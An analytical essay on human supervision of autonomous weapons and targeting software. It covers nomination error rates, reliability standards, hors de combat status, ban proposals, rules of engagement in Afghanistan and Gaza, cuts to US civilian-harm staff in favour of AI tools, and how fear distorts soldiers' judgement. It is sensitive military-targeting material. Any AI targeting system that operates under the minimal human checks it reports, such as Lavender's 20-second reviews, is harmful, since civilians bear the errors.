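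The 5 per cent figure can also mislead, because it describes nominations rather than the risk to families on the road. Over two hours, the chance that the software nominates at least one civilian vehicle is about one in three, whether or not the enemy comes. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. A one-in-three chance seems enough to meet that description. On this reading, the two-hour search would be unlawful even with the column on its way, however valuable a target it was.

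A sergeant who checks every nomination by video can catch a wrong one before it leads to a strike, but the share of nominations that are wrong affects how carefully the sergeant checks. People monitor a system less carefully the more reliable they believe it to be, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, and may ignore one known for false alarms. A sergeant who has seen nineteen correct nominations may barely look at the twentieth, and one who has seen a string of farm trailers may dismiss a real troop carrier.

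### Why one test score cannot certify a weapon

The calculation held the software's error rates constant, but in practice they change from place to place, as Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. His simplest example is a rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory but may jam more in a forest, more again in a swamp, and most of all in a sandy desert. The user matters too, since a trained marine in the desert will keep clearing sand from the breech. Wood concludes that a weapon's reliability can be stated only for a particular task and a particular user.

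An average can also hide where the errors come from. Suppose the 0.5 per cent came from a trial with 400 civilian vehicles, and the software's two mistakes both involved tracked excavators. If those were the only excavators in the trial, the average is almost useless for predicting errors on this road. The munition would probably attack an excavator if one were there, but might make no mistakes on a night without one. The captain needs to see the list of errors as well as the percentage.

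Wood distinguishes unreliable weapons from reliable ones that people use in the wrong place. An anti-radiation missile flies towards the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If it hits the transmitter, it has worked as designed, and the fault lies with whoever fired it where military and civilian sources were both present. The technicians who maintain the weapon, load it and deal with jamming are also responsible, because Wood counts their skill as part of its reliability.

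He takes this as an argument against blanket conclusions about autonomous weapons. He is right about test scores, because a result in one place, good or bad, does not show whether a weapon is acceptable elsewhere. But his argument still allows a general rule against a particular use. If the conditions in which a weapon works safely hardly ever occur in war, or a commander cannot recognise them in time, judging each case separately will nearly always give the same answer, and a general rule will be easier to follow. Critics of autonomous weapons think this is true of attacks on people.

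### Why people are harder to target than tanks or radars

A sensor can measure a tank's shape, heat and engine noise, but a person's legal status depends on what they are doing and why, and may change within seconds, for example if they surrender.

Surrender has no fixed signal. The ICRC's position paper explains that some states, including Belgium and France, regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, regard it as a request to talk. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one bringing a weapon to the shoulder. Even if machines can recognise raised hands, as Wood argues, someone still has to decide what the gesture means when, for example, another soldier alongside is still shooting.

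A badly wounded soldier may lie still, thrash about in pain, or crawl towards the enemy's line in search of a medic. A healthy soldier may also lie still to hide, or crawl forward to attack, but only the wounded soldier could be hors de combat.

Whether civilians are protected from attack can depend on their intention. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he does it to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in the fighting and loses his protection while he does so. If he intends to sell them for his own profit, he remains protected. A camera would record the same thing in both cases. A target profile for "person with a weapon" would reverse the presumption that he is a civilian.

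For these reasons, Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on area and time, or an empty landscape, could ever be enough for a weapon aimed at people. They think such a weapon would probably always need a human supervisor, and perhaps one who selects each target, in which case it would no longer be autonomous. When they wrote in 2020, some armed forces already used robotic sentry guns this way. When a gun detected a person, control passed to an operator, who decided whether to fire.

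### Whether each weapon needs its own standard

Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that a person can be out of the fight in relation to one weapon but not another, so no single definition of "out of the fight" would work for every autonomous weapon.

Umbrello and Wood start from the rule that protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". They imagine a tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in the open desert. The Iraqis are healthy and armed, and have not surrendered. But they have only rifles and no radio, nobody else is nearby, and the tank crews know all this. Because the Iraqis cannot harm the tanks, Umbrello and Wood consider them out of combat, so the crews may not simply kill them. The crews may drive on, disarm them or take them prisoner. If the Iraqis refuse an order to throw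 down their rifles, they lose their protection.

In a second version, infantry accompany the tanks. The Iraqis are now even more outmatched, but they are lawful targets because they could shoot the infantrymen. Umbrello and Wood infer that the lawfulness of attacking soldiers depends on whether they have any power to harm their enemy, and that being unable to defend themselves is not enough to protect them.

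Under this standard, a machine may be allowed to attack a group of people in one situation but not in another. A fully autonomous Reaper drone on its way to attack an insurgent leader should not attack a company of fighters in the hills below who have no means of hitting it. If the drone is escorting American commandos through those hills, it may attack the fighters. A rifleman can destroy a lightly built ground robot, so it will meet fewer powerless enemies than a heavily armoured one. What the standard permits can also change during a battle. While an army is fighting for a city, enemy soldiers can harm civilians and remain targets, but once the army holds the city, many more people are in its power. Because districts may change hands every day, commanders need to be able to update the weapon's instructions quickly.

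Umbrello and Wood acknowledge that their reading protects more soldiers than the usual reading does, and that people can reasonably disagree about who is in whose power. They have no direct answer to the objection that an army may lawfully bomb a supply train far from the front, although the soldiers aboard can neither defend themselves nor harm anyone yet. Instead, they reply that the existing rules are also inconsistent, since they protect a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks.

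Their reading also has a practical problem. The fighters in the hills are not in the drone's power in the ordinary sense, because it cannot take them prisoner, and they may attack someone else tomorrow. They also cannot tell that they are being treated as protected, which makes it hard for them to comply with the rule. If they run for cover, they might be trying to escape, which would end their protection.

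The conclusion about weapons holds under the ordinary rule as well as the wide reading. What a weapon should treat as surrender or incapacity depends on what its sensors can detect, whom it is protecting and whether there is time to wait. An uncrewed weapon with no friendly troops nearby can hold fire with little risk, while a sentry gun at the gate of a camp has less time, so a single standard set in the factory would not suit both. Umbrello and Wood judged in 2021 that machines could not yet make such assessments, and concluded that commanders must keep control of how the weapon classifies people.

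### Banning autonomous attacks on people

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their operators cannot predict (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). The ICRC is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

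Supporters of a ban argue partly from the risk of error described above. The ICRC adds that the danger grows with the number of weapons. If an armed force sent a swarm that could not recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, the weapons could go on striking until nobody was left alive, which might violate the prohibition on denying quarter. The ICRC also argues that a ban would be easier to agree now than after armed forces had built autonomous weapons for use against people, because so far they have mostly used them against objects. States prohibited blinding lasers, for example, before anyone used them widely.

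Article 36 objects to such attacks even if the weapon hits the right person, because nobody has considered the individual it kills, given a reason for the killing or had the chance to show mercy. The policy note also warns of discrimination. In so-called signature strikes, drone crews attacked groups of men who behaved like militants, without knowing who they were. Critics say this left civilian men of military age less protected than other civilians. Software trained on such decisions could repeat them on a larger scale.

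Opponents of a ban can answer the argument from error by saying that if a machine could one day recognise surrender and wounds more reliably than a frightened infantryman, a ban would lead to more deaths. Article 36 calls this an "imaginary techno-fix" and thinks policy should not rest on it. This is a fair reason not to permit such weapons yet, but a poor one for banning them permanently. The objections about reasons and mercy would apply even to a perfect machine, and no test could settle them.

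Wood offers a harder case, which does not depend on future technology. An army sends autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench where there are no civilians, and restricts them to that trench and to a short period. The army could lawfully shell the same trench, and gunners do not make a new judgement about each man while the shells are falling. Wood suggests that drones under these limits may not need direct human oversight either.

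Limits on area and time remove the danger to civilians here, but they do much less for the soldiers in the trench. Shells that wound a man do not then seek him out, and he may survive the shelling to surrender or be treated. A drone that looks for human shapes may find him on the trench floor and attack him. Umbrello and Wood themselves note that an attack nearby may lawfully harm wounded soldiers as long as nobody makes them its object. The drone comes much closer to making the wounded man its object than the gunner does. Wood's comparison would be convincing if realistic trials had shown that the drones spare the wounded and those who surrender. Without such trials, a person should approve each attack, and if jamming prevents that, the army can still use artillery.

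One might also object that the ban would stop the captain's munition from attacking one soldier on foot but not a troop carrier with ten inside. Since the soldiers in the carrier are just as human, the ICRC would have to answer that the carrier can be identified more reliably and remains a military objective for longer. Article 36 accepts the objection and concludes that a ban on targeting people is not enough, because weapons aimed at vehicles and buildings also kill people and need their own limits.

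The line is useful to the captain because it shows when the target profile stops working. Once the carrier halts and its hatches open, the munition is in practice attacking people, and the profile contains nothing about them. If the munition can detect that a vehicle has stopped, the captain should set it to break off until the sergeant has looked. Otherwise, someone has to watch for vehicles stopping.

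## Adapting the criteria to the kind of conflict

The captain's limits suit one road on one night. Permission to search "the open stretch" would be useless in a besieged city that had none. Most of the governments in Geneva accepted that supervision has to vary with the conflict. But a commander who finds a safeguard inconvenient can always claim that this war is different, so armed forces need to decide in advance which safeguards can change and who may change them.

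### What may change and what may not

The legal rules on attack are a minimum in every conflict, however dangerous the enemy. They can still produce different results, because what is feasible or excessive depends on the facts. A patrol in a quiet town can walk round a building to find out who is inside, but a brigade under shellfire often can't.

Above this minimum, governments can tighten or loosen their rules of engagement, move the power to approve a strike from a captain to a general, or let an autonomous weapon search for longer. They can also decide how much risk to civilians to tolerate, for example by requiring a general's approval for any strike that planners expect to kill more than two civilians. Such a threshold determines only who must review the strike. If the target is trivial, killing even one civilian may be excessive, and a general's approval does not make an excessive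 strike lawful.

Military policy can be stricter than the law. In May 2009, US aircraft bombed the Afghan village of Garani during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009). US Central Command, which oversaw the war, concluded that the strikes were lawful. But it recommended that troops treat avoiding civilian casualties as a basic part of succeeding in their mission, unless they faced a direct or imminent threat.

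Allies in the same war can also set different rules. When NATO's force in Afghanistan tightened its rules in July 2009, Royal Air Force officers said the change only brought it into line with long-standing British procedures (AIN, *ISAF adopts UK air rules*, 2009).

### Five settings compared

The table suggests a starting point for each setting. All the entries assume that the force meets the legal minimum.

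| Setting | What the supervisor faces | Who decides, and when | Tolerated risk to civilians | Limits on an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea | Very fast targets, usually with nobody inside | The ship's commander, on switching the system on; the crew can veto if time allows | Very low, mainly to airliners and merchant ships | Only objects with a missile's speed and course; approval needed when crewed aircraft are near |
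| Large-scale land war | Many targets, heavy losses, jammed links | Commanders near the front, often in advance | Depends on the target's importance; can be higher than in counterinsurgency | Military objects only, in a small area that scouts have just checked |
| Urban fighting | Civilians and fighters in the same buildings | A person approves each attack with a current view of the target | Low, because each strike endangers people nobody can see | No searching alone; small warheads |
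| Counterinsurgency | Fighters living among people whose support both sides need | A person approves each attack; senior officers approve strikes on homes | Well below the legal limit | As in urban fighting, even in open country |
| Occupation | Residents under the army's control | Police rules for most incidents; a person approves any attack if fighting resumes | None in police work | No autonomous attacks on people or ordinary vehicles |

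The criteria are strictest under occupation because an army that controls a town can surround a house, wait and make an arrest. Even people who otherwise give soldiers wide latitude accept this. Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, wrote in a 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books that territory under a state's effective control calls for police activity, which allows no collateral damage.

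One war can include all five settings. An army may storm a city and be running it within days, while its ships shoot down missiles off the coast. A single set of orders for the whole war will be wrong for some of those who receive it. It is safer to tie orders to a place and a task, and to state what would change them. If the front moved past the road near the town and the company stayed behind as an occupying force, the captain should ground the munitions and set up checkpoints.

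### A trench and a sniper

In June 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, a catalogue of fictional military situations that governments can use to test their rules. Each scenario first describes the mission and its surroundings, then lists ways to use an autonomous weapon. Users can set conditions such as the quality of the intelligence or the presence of civilians to favourable, adverse or uncertain. The compendium includes legal questions for users to answer.

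In one scenario, a brigade from the state of Alpha must break through a mountain defensive line on a front of about 500 metres. A reinforced battalion from neighbouring Beta occupies the trenches and bunkers, with a command post in a hardened shelter near the second trench. The nearest settlement is hours away. Fog limits visibility to several hundred metres, and the brigade commander believes any delay will let Beta strengthen the line. The commander has no authority to fire beyond the sector.

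The command post is the best target for an autonomous weapon. It is a fixed military object, so planners can approve the strike in advance and limit the weapon to one attack on that shelter within a few minutes. This works in the favourable version, where several sensors confirm the location. In the uncertain version, there are signs that Beta may have moved the post, so someone needs to confirm the location shortly before the strike.

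The trenches are harder, even without civilians. In another variation, the troops may have a small military medical facility among them, with wounded soldiers inside. Fog makes it harder for sensors to recognise them, and a weapon that attacks "occupied bunkers" could attack the medics' bunker too. As in Wood's trench, a person should approve each attack on the soldiers, with artillery as the fallback. Artillery cannot distinguish the wounded either, so if the brigade has reason to suspect that the facility is there, it should try to locate the facility and keep its fire away. Once Alpha's engineers enter the lane, any weapon that targets human shapes also endangers them.

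The other scenario takes place five years later. Alpha now governs the area but is fighting an armed group there. In the centre of the city of Gamma, a sniper wounds a soldier on patrol and keeps firing at intervals from the upper floor of a civilian building. Residents are still moving through the streets, and Alpha cannot seal off the neighbourhood without seriously disrupting their lives. Alpha may attack only the sniper and buildings directly associated with the threat.

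Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the weapon's target is the sniper or the sniper's location. If the target is the location, the weapon may kill whoever is at the window when it arrives, such as a tenant looking out. So an operator should use live video to identify the person with the rifle, and consider who might be in the next flat, before approving the strike. If Alpha has located only the building the shots are coming from, it should not strike. The patrol can pull back under smoke or a ground team can go in, although both options put soldiers at risk.

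The compendium also lists using an autonomous weapon to block the sniper's escape. This is the worst of its options, because once the sniper drops the rifle and runs downstairs, he looks like any other resident fleeing the shooting.

The difference comes from the conditions at each target, not simply from one conflict being between states and the other an insurgency. A medical facility in the trench would make closer supervision necessary there, and evidence that the residents had left the building would make a strike in Gamma easier to justify. The compendium also includes urban attacks in the war between Alpha and Beta. Users should therefore change one condition at a time and record which changes alter their answer. The force's rules of engagement should mention those conditions.

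### Restricting force in Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, in June 2009, a month after the Garani strikes. In July he issued a tactical directive ordering commanders to limit the use of force, such as close air support, against homes and other places where it was likely to kill civilians. They could bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions. His reasons were military as well as humanitarian. The U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* quotes his warning against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians and so alienating the population.

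Commanders had to weigh the immediate advantage of a strike against the long-term harm from civilian deaths, according to ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. Shortly before the directive came out, a coalition official said it would order troops to break away from militants hiding among villagers (Pulitzer Center's *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (2009)). Afghan troops also had to accompany all searches of civilian compounds, The Washington Times (2009) reported. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described the aim as reserving close air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun. A coalition spokesman, asked whether this would encourage insurgents to hide behind civilians, said they already did, because they wanted ISAF to escalate fights inside villages.

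Many soldiers thought the restrictions put them in danger. Michael Hastings's 2010 Rolling Stone profile of McChrystal describes troops near Kandahar who had printed instructions to patrol only where they were reasonably certain they would not have to defend themselves with lethal force. Their commander had repeatedly asked to demolish a house the Taliban used as a fighting position, but his superiors refused, and one of his soldiers died there. Hastings added that the instructions were stricter than McChrystal had intended because officers down the chain of command had distorted them.

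McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, forbade subordinates to tighten the guidance without his approval, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* (2010), a release from the US military's media service. He also told commanders to use all assets to keep their troops safe, and said he did not want to undermine the judgement of tactical commanders, as a Department of Defense release records. Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement* (2010), an advocacy site's summary of an article in Time, reports that he extended the restrictions on air strikes, so his changes did not necessarily loosen the rules.

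The evidence suggests that the directive helped, but it is incomplete. The ICRC credits the directive, and the changes in tactics and training that followed, with improved security and many fewer civilian casualties. The UN attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008 and 596 in 2009. But the directive was in force for only half of 2009, and ISAF was also changing its strategy and receiving large reinforcements. Because of these other changes, the rise in coalition deaths in 2009 and 2010 doesn't show that the restrictions caused more soldiers to die.

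A better test of McChrystal's reasoning is whether civilian deaths led to more attacks on his troops. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro, 2010) compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. It found that insurgent violence rose in a district in the months after international forces killed civilians there, but found no similar reaction in Iraq. These results support the directive in Afghanistan but suggest that commanders should not assume the same military benefit everywhere. Where that benefit is absent, the case for stricter rules has to rest on the value of civilians' lives, which is the same in every war.

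### Whether to carry the restrictions into large-scale war

Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the US Army's most senior lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden feared that the army had learned the wrong lesson from these years. The army had listed the capabilities it lacked for a war against a major power, and in 2021 Pede and Hayden added what they called the "eighteenth gap", a lack of legal room for commanders to act. The Lieber Institute's *Multi-Domain Operations* attributes this gap to past experience and policy carrying over.

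They argued that governments had written strict rules of engagement for counterinsurgency and counterterrorism, where US forces usually controlled the air and could often watch a target for hours. After two decades, people came to treat these policies as law. *Closing the Gaps*, published on EJIL: Talk!, describes the same concern. Pede had told a conference in 2020 that a war against a major power would be "violent, vicious, and fast". In such a war, a battalion commander might have no drone overhead and only a few minutes before enemy rocket launchers moved. If the commander waited for video and a general's approval because that was how the army fought in Afghanistan, the rockets might destroy the battalion.

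According to a US Army text carried by DVIDS, today's senior leaders learned their jobs under detailed rules on when a commander had to be involved in a decision that might harm civilians, and they will fall back on those rules unless the army trains them otherwise. Soldiers who do not understand the law are also more likely to break it, according to the same text.

Pede and Hayden were right that an approval rule for one campaign does not bind commanders in another. Modirzadeh (2025), in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, accepts that military lawyers who share Pede and Hayden's view want to keep the law and apply it in a form they consider workable. She objects that they turn the law's minimum into the most protection civilians can expect. They give more weight to speed and the military's own discretion, and less to policy restrictions and outside scrutiny. She argues that in a large war this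 would mean extraordinarily high levels of civilian death and destruction.

The legal duty to take feasible precautions requires more of a force that can do more. If the battalion has a drone that can check the launchers without delaying the strike, the law may require using it, even if such checks began as policy in Afghanistan. Large wars also include cities and occupied towns, so an army that trains its soldiers to drop every counterinsurgency habit will need some of those habits again within weeks.

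The earlier wars were also not always restrained. *Legal-ism Mission Creep* (Forst, 2026) describes a US air strike near the Syrian town of Baghuz in March 2019, in which one 500-pound bomb and two 2,000-pound bombs killed about 70 people. Forst writes that most of them were civilians.

Recent US policy has moved towards fewer restrictions, though not in the way Pede and Hayden proposed. Soon after taking office in 2025, Pete Hegseth asked the country's top commanders about cutting the programme that helped them avoid and investigate civilian harm. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), he offered three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep one small office in Washington or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command wanted to keep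 all 16 of its specialists and warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and make lethal operations less efficient.

Hegseth cut most of the programme anyway. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that its main centre went from 40 staff to nine. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) says the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to The New Republic, a defence official told The Intercept, which published Turse's article, that the Maven targeting system offered a better layer of protection. But Maven cannot replace the person who asks whether the data is out of date, which was apparently the failure at Minab.

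The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by US operations in 2025, compared with one in 2023 and two in 2024, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Two strikes in Yemen caused most of the deaths, ProPublica reports. The figures do not prove that the staff cuts caused the deaths, because the United States also fought a much more intense air campaign that year.

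Pede and Hayden's argument gives little support to these cuts. They wanted to free commanders under attack from slow approvals, but the civilian-harm specialists worked mainly in headquarters, where they could study a target area before a strike. The campaign in Yemen was also not a war for national survival. RecentlyHeard reports that by mid-2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring up to half of the lost posts, after its inspector general found that the cuts might have broken laws on protecting civilians. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September 2026 the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the group.

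### Tolerated losses and short checks in Gaza

The most serious recent allegations about loosened supervision concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender that listed tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name early in the war, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

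The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition and the army's own restrictions. It also said its procedures required an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm before each strike.

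These accounts conflict on policy, but both could be partly true. A procedure can require independent verification while an overworked analyst spends 20 seconds on it. Records of how long each check took and how often analysts rejected a nomination would help settle the matter, but the military has not published them. Outsiders have struggled to judge individual strikes. In May 2024, the US government considered it reasonable to assess that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law, as Modirzadeh notes. But it reached no conclusion about specific incidents, partly because it had no personnel on the ground.

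If the officers' account is accurate, the checks did not meet the criterion of enough time for judgement. Confirming that someone is a man doesn't establish that he is a fighter, or whether there is a family in the next room. An army may lawfully set a ceiling of 20 tolerated deaths, above which nobody can approve a strike, provided that someone also weighs each strike below it. If officers treated 20 as an allowance for each junior militant, nobody was making the judgement that the proportionality rule requires.

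The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a single strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after the attack but said its forces had obeyed the law.

### Whether a just cause permits more

People who feel they are fighting for survival may ask why they should follow the same rules as the aggressor. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, rejects a version of this objection in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He calls it the sliding scale, meaning that the more just a side's cause is, the more rules it may break to win. He argues that civilians do not lose their rights when the army attacking them has a better cause. The scale would also be useless in practice, since nearly every army thinks its cause is just.

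Walzer nevertheless allows one exception, which he calls a "supreme emergency". A state may override the rights of innocent people if it faces an imminent danger of an extraordinary kind, such as enslavement or massacre, and has no other way to avert it. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities when it was fighting Nazi Germany almost alone and had few other means of attack. He thinks the exception may have covered the early raids, but not most of the bombing, which came after the danger of defeat had passed. Even when the exception applies, he holds that the leaders who use it are guilty of killing innocent people.

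One objection is that Walzer has only made the scale steeper, so that the rules hold firmly until the last moment and then give way completely. Leaders also find it easy to believe that their emergency is supreme. The law contains no such exception, and the ban on making civilians the object of attack binds even a state close to defeat. An armed force therefore cannot write the exception into its orders. Pede also called war between major powers "existential", but he was asking commanders to use all the freedom the law gives them, a much smaller claim than Walzer's.

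### How much risk soldiers should accept

A more common question is whether soldiers have to put themselves in danger to spare civilians. The argument starts from the doctrine of double effect, which permits an attack that will foreseeably harm civilians as long as the attacker does not intend the harm and it is not disproportionate. Walzer thought this standard was too easy to satisfy, and added that attackers must try to reduce the harm, even at some risk to themselves. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, Luban (2011) treats this revision as central to Walzer's book.

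Kasher and Yadlin say they accept the revision, but they deny that "cost" has to mean danger to soldiers. In their letter, they point to Israel's 2008–2009 operation in Gaza, in which the army dropped leaflets, made more than 150,000 warning calls and fired non-lethal warning shots. They argue that if civilians remain after such efforts, and the state does not control the territory, it has no justification for endangering its troops to protect them. A conscript, they add, is a citizen in uniform, and the state has special duties to its citizens.

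In their reply, Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit recall the "free fire zones" of the Vietnam War. American forces warned civilians to leave, but some stayed because they were ill, were caring for relatives or had nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare such people has to find out whether they are still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk. Margalit and Walzer also reject the appeal to effective control, because an army that already controlled a place would not need to attack it.

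Margalit and Walzer's guideline is to fight among the other side's civilians with the same care as among one's own citizens. They imagine that the Lebanese group Hezbollah has captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, a critique of the guideline, explains that under the guideline, the most harm Israel would accept to its own captured citizens there should also be the limit elsewhere. After other readers objected, Margalit and Walzer clarified in their reply to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues that they were not asking states to treat foreigners as citizens in everything. For example, the United States does not owe Afghans health care.

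The strongest argument for Kasher and Yadlin's position is that conscripts did not choose the danger. A later letter in The New York Review of Books contrasts them with professional soldiers, for whom the risk of death comes with the job. But the civilians in the building did not choose the danger either, and they are unarmed. McMahan's *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* adds that any priority for soldiers' safety could apply only to those fighting a just war, because soldiers cannot be entitled to kill additional civilians to protect themselves while pursuing unjust aims.

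The sniper case in Gamma shows why control of territory is a poor test of whether soldiers must accept risk for civilians. Alpha is sovereign there, but the armed group moves freely in some streets. On Kasher and Yadlin's view, Alpha's soldiers might have to accept danger for residents on one side of a street but not for those on the other. Margalit and Walzer's guideline is easier to apply. The patrol's commander would consider whether he would approve the strike if his own relatives might be in the next flat. This does not settle how much risk the soldiers have to accept, but it rules out giving the residents less weight because of who they are.

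Drones weaken the case for refusing to check a building for residents. If a small camera drone can fly past the windows, Alpha may lose only a drone and two minutes, during which the patrol stays behind cover. An army that has such drones can no longer argue that every check puts a soldier's life at risk.

### A test for any change

Before a force loosens or tightens supervision, it should record who authorised the change, on what evidence, and for how long. A legal adviser has to check first that the change meets the legal minimum, because no authorisation, evidence or time limit can justify going below it.

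Whoever authorises a change to the criteria must have the power to make it and be accountable for it. This applies to tightening the criteria as well as loosening them, because soldiers suffer from restrictions that nobody at the top intended. The evidence for the change should concern the present conflict and include the views of people who would have expected a different answer. An end date matters most for emergency measures, since officers get used to them and forget that they were exceptional.

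McChrystal's directive meets the criteria fairly well. He issued it under his own name and gave his reasons, and events in Afghanistan supported them. It had no end date, but Petraeus replaced it after 13 months, and General John Allen issued another revision in November 2011, according to ISAF (2011). Hegseth is clearly responsible for his cuts, but he made them against the advice of every commander he asked and apparently set no date to review them. The reported Israeli order came from the high command within hours of the attack. Urgency might explain a temporary order, but it would not justify keeping the same ceiling once officers had time to study its results.

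Suppose the enemy column on the road near the town breaks through, and two troop carriers stop among the first houses. The captain needs battalion's permission for each strike inside the town, and each call is taking six minutes. A scout has just seen the last residents leave, so the battalion commander could let the captain approve strikes on those houses' side of the road for one hour without calling. The legal adviser agrees, and the log records the commander's name, the scout's report and the time. The sergeant still has to select each vehicle by video. The permission ends at once if the scout sees anyone return. Otherwise it ends after the hour unless the battalion commander renews it.

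## What fear, fatigue and shock do to judgement

The battalion commander's one-hour permission depends on a scout, a sergeant and a captain all still thinking clearly. The scout may be hiding a few hundred metres from soldiers who would kill him, the sergeant has been awake since the previous morning, and the captain may just have lost a platoon leader. Fear, fatigue and shock lead to different mistakes, though armies often call all three combat stress. A frightened person is more likely to see the threat he expects, and a tired person is more likely to overlook a problem he has not anticipated. The evidence on shock is the weakest, because researchers cannot reproduce the death of a soldier's friend in an experiment.

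### Fear and the decision to shoot

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, tested 36 police officers with a video on which suspects suddenly appeared. Some suspects had a gun and fired it, and others had no gun and surrendered. Each officer took the test both with a small cannon that could shoot plastic bullets at them and with the cannon switched off. With the cannon on, the officers were more likely to shoot suspects who were surrendering. They also responded faster to suspects with guns, but their shots were less accurate.

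The researchers recorded the officers' eye movements and found that anxiety did not seem to change where they looked. They concluded that anxious officers acted more on what they expected to see and less on what was in front of them.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, review research that treats the decision to shoot as a gradual accumulation of evidence. Suppose an officer takes a series of brief glimpses, each of which gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and decides once the glimpses for one answer outnumber those for the other by five (the numbers are invented). Faced with an unarmed man, this officer will wrongly shoot about 12 per cent of the time. Now suppose that fear gives "gun" a head start of two glimpses. Each glimpse is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the chance of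 shooting the unarmed man rises to about 28 per cent. If the man is armed, the officer decides after 13 glimpses on average, down from 19. The head start therefore produces both the faster responses to guns and the additional shots at surrendering people seen in the experiment.

These errors matter for the rule on people who are hors de combat because fear made officers more likely to shoot someone who was surrendering. Clumsiness alone would have led to errors in both directions, with officers sometimes shooting a person who was surrendering and sometimes sparing one who was about to fire.

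A companion experiment, *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), supports the same conclusion. Officers facing an approaching suspect fired earlier when the threat was high, but the threat did not change their estimates of the suspect's distance. A frightened sentry could therefore tell a supervisor how far away a car is as accurately as he would when calm, and still fire too soon.

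Other results are less clear. *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) found that only the level of threat determined which action officers took to control a suspect during an arrest. But officers who felt more anxious communicated less well and were worse at using proportionate force. The study measured this anxiety but did not manipulate it, so less skilled officers may have been more anxious because they knew they were struggling. Eye movements may matter more than the cannon experiment suggests. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that accurate decisions were associated with efficient attention to the relevant details. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18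 to 71 per cent during the encounter. Looking at the hands is probably necessary but does not guarantee a good decision.

None of these experiments put anyone in mortal danger. A plastic bullet stings, and the officer knows that the test will soon end. Real fear might have a larger effect, or a different one, such as freezing. Police officers also expect most of the people they meet to be harmless, whereas an infantryman in a trench expects most to be dangerous. The experiments are good evidence for the direction of the error, but the captain cannot use them to estimate how often a frightened soldier will make it.

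### Fear and memory

Supervisors also rely on what people remember, for instance when a scout reports who was in a house. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, studied this kind of memory at a US military survival school, where trainees spend time in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. The participants were 509 active-duty personnel. Some went through a harsh interrogation, in which a clearly visible interrogator confronted and threatened them for more than 30 minutes, according to Innovations Report's *Eyewitness memory poor in highly intense and stressful situations*. Others had a milder interrogation.

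About a day after their release, the participants tried to identify their interrogator. In a live line-up, about 30 per cent chose correctly after the harsh interrogation, compared with about 62 per cent after the milder one. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025) reports that officers who were certain of their choice were no more likely to be correct than those who had doubts.

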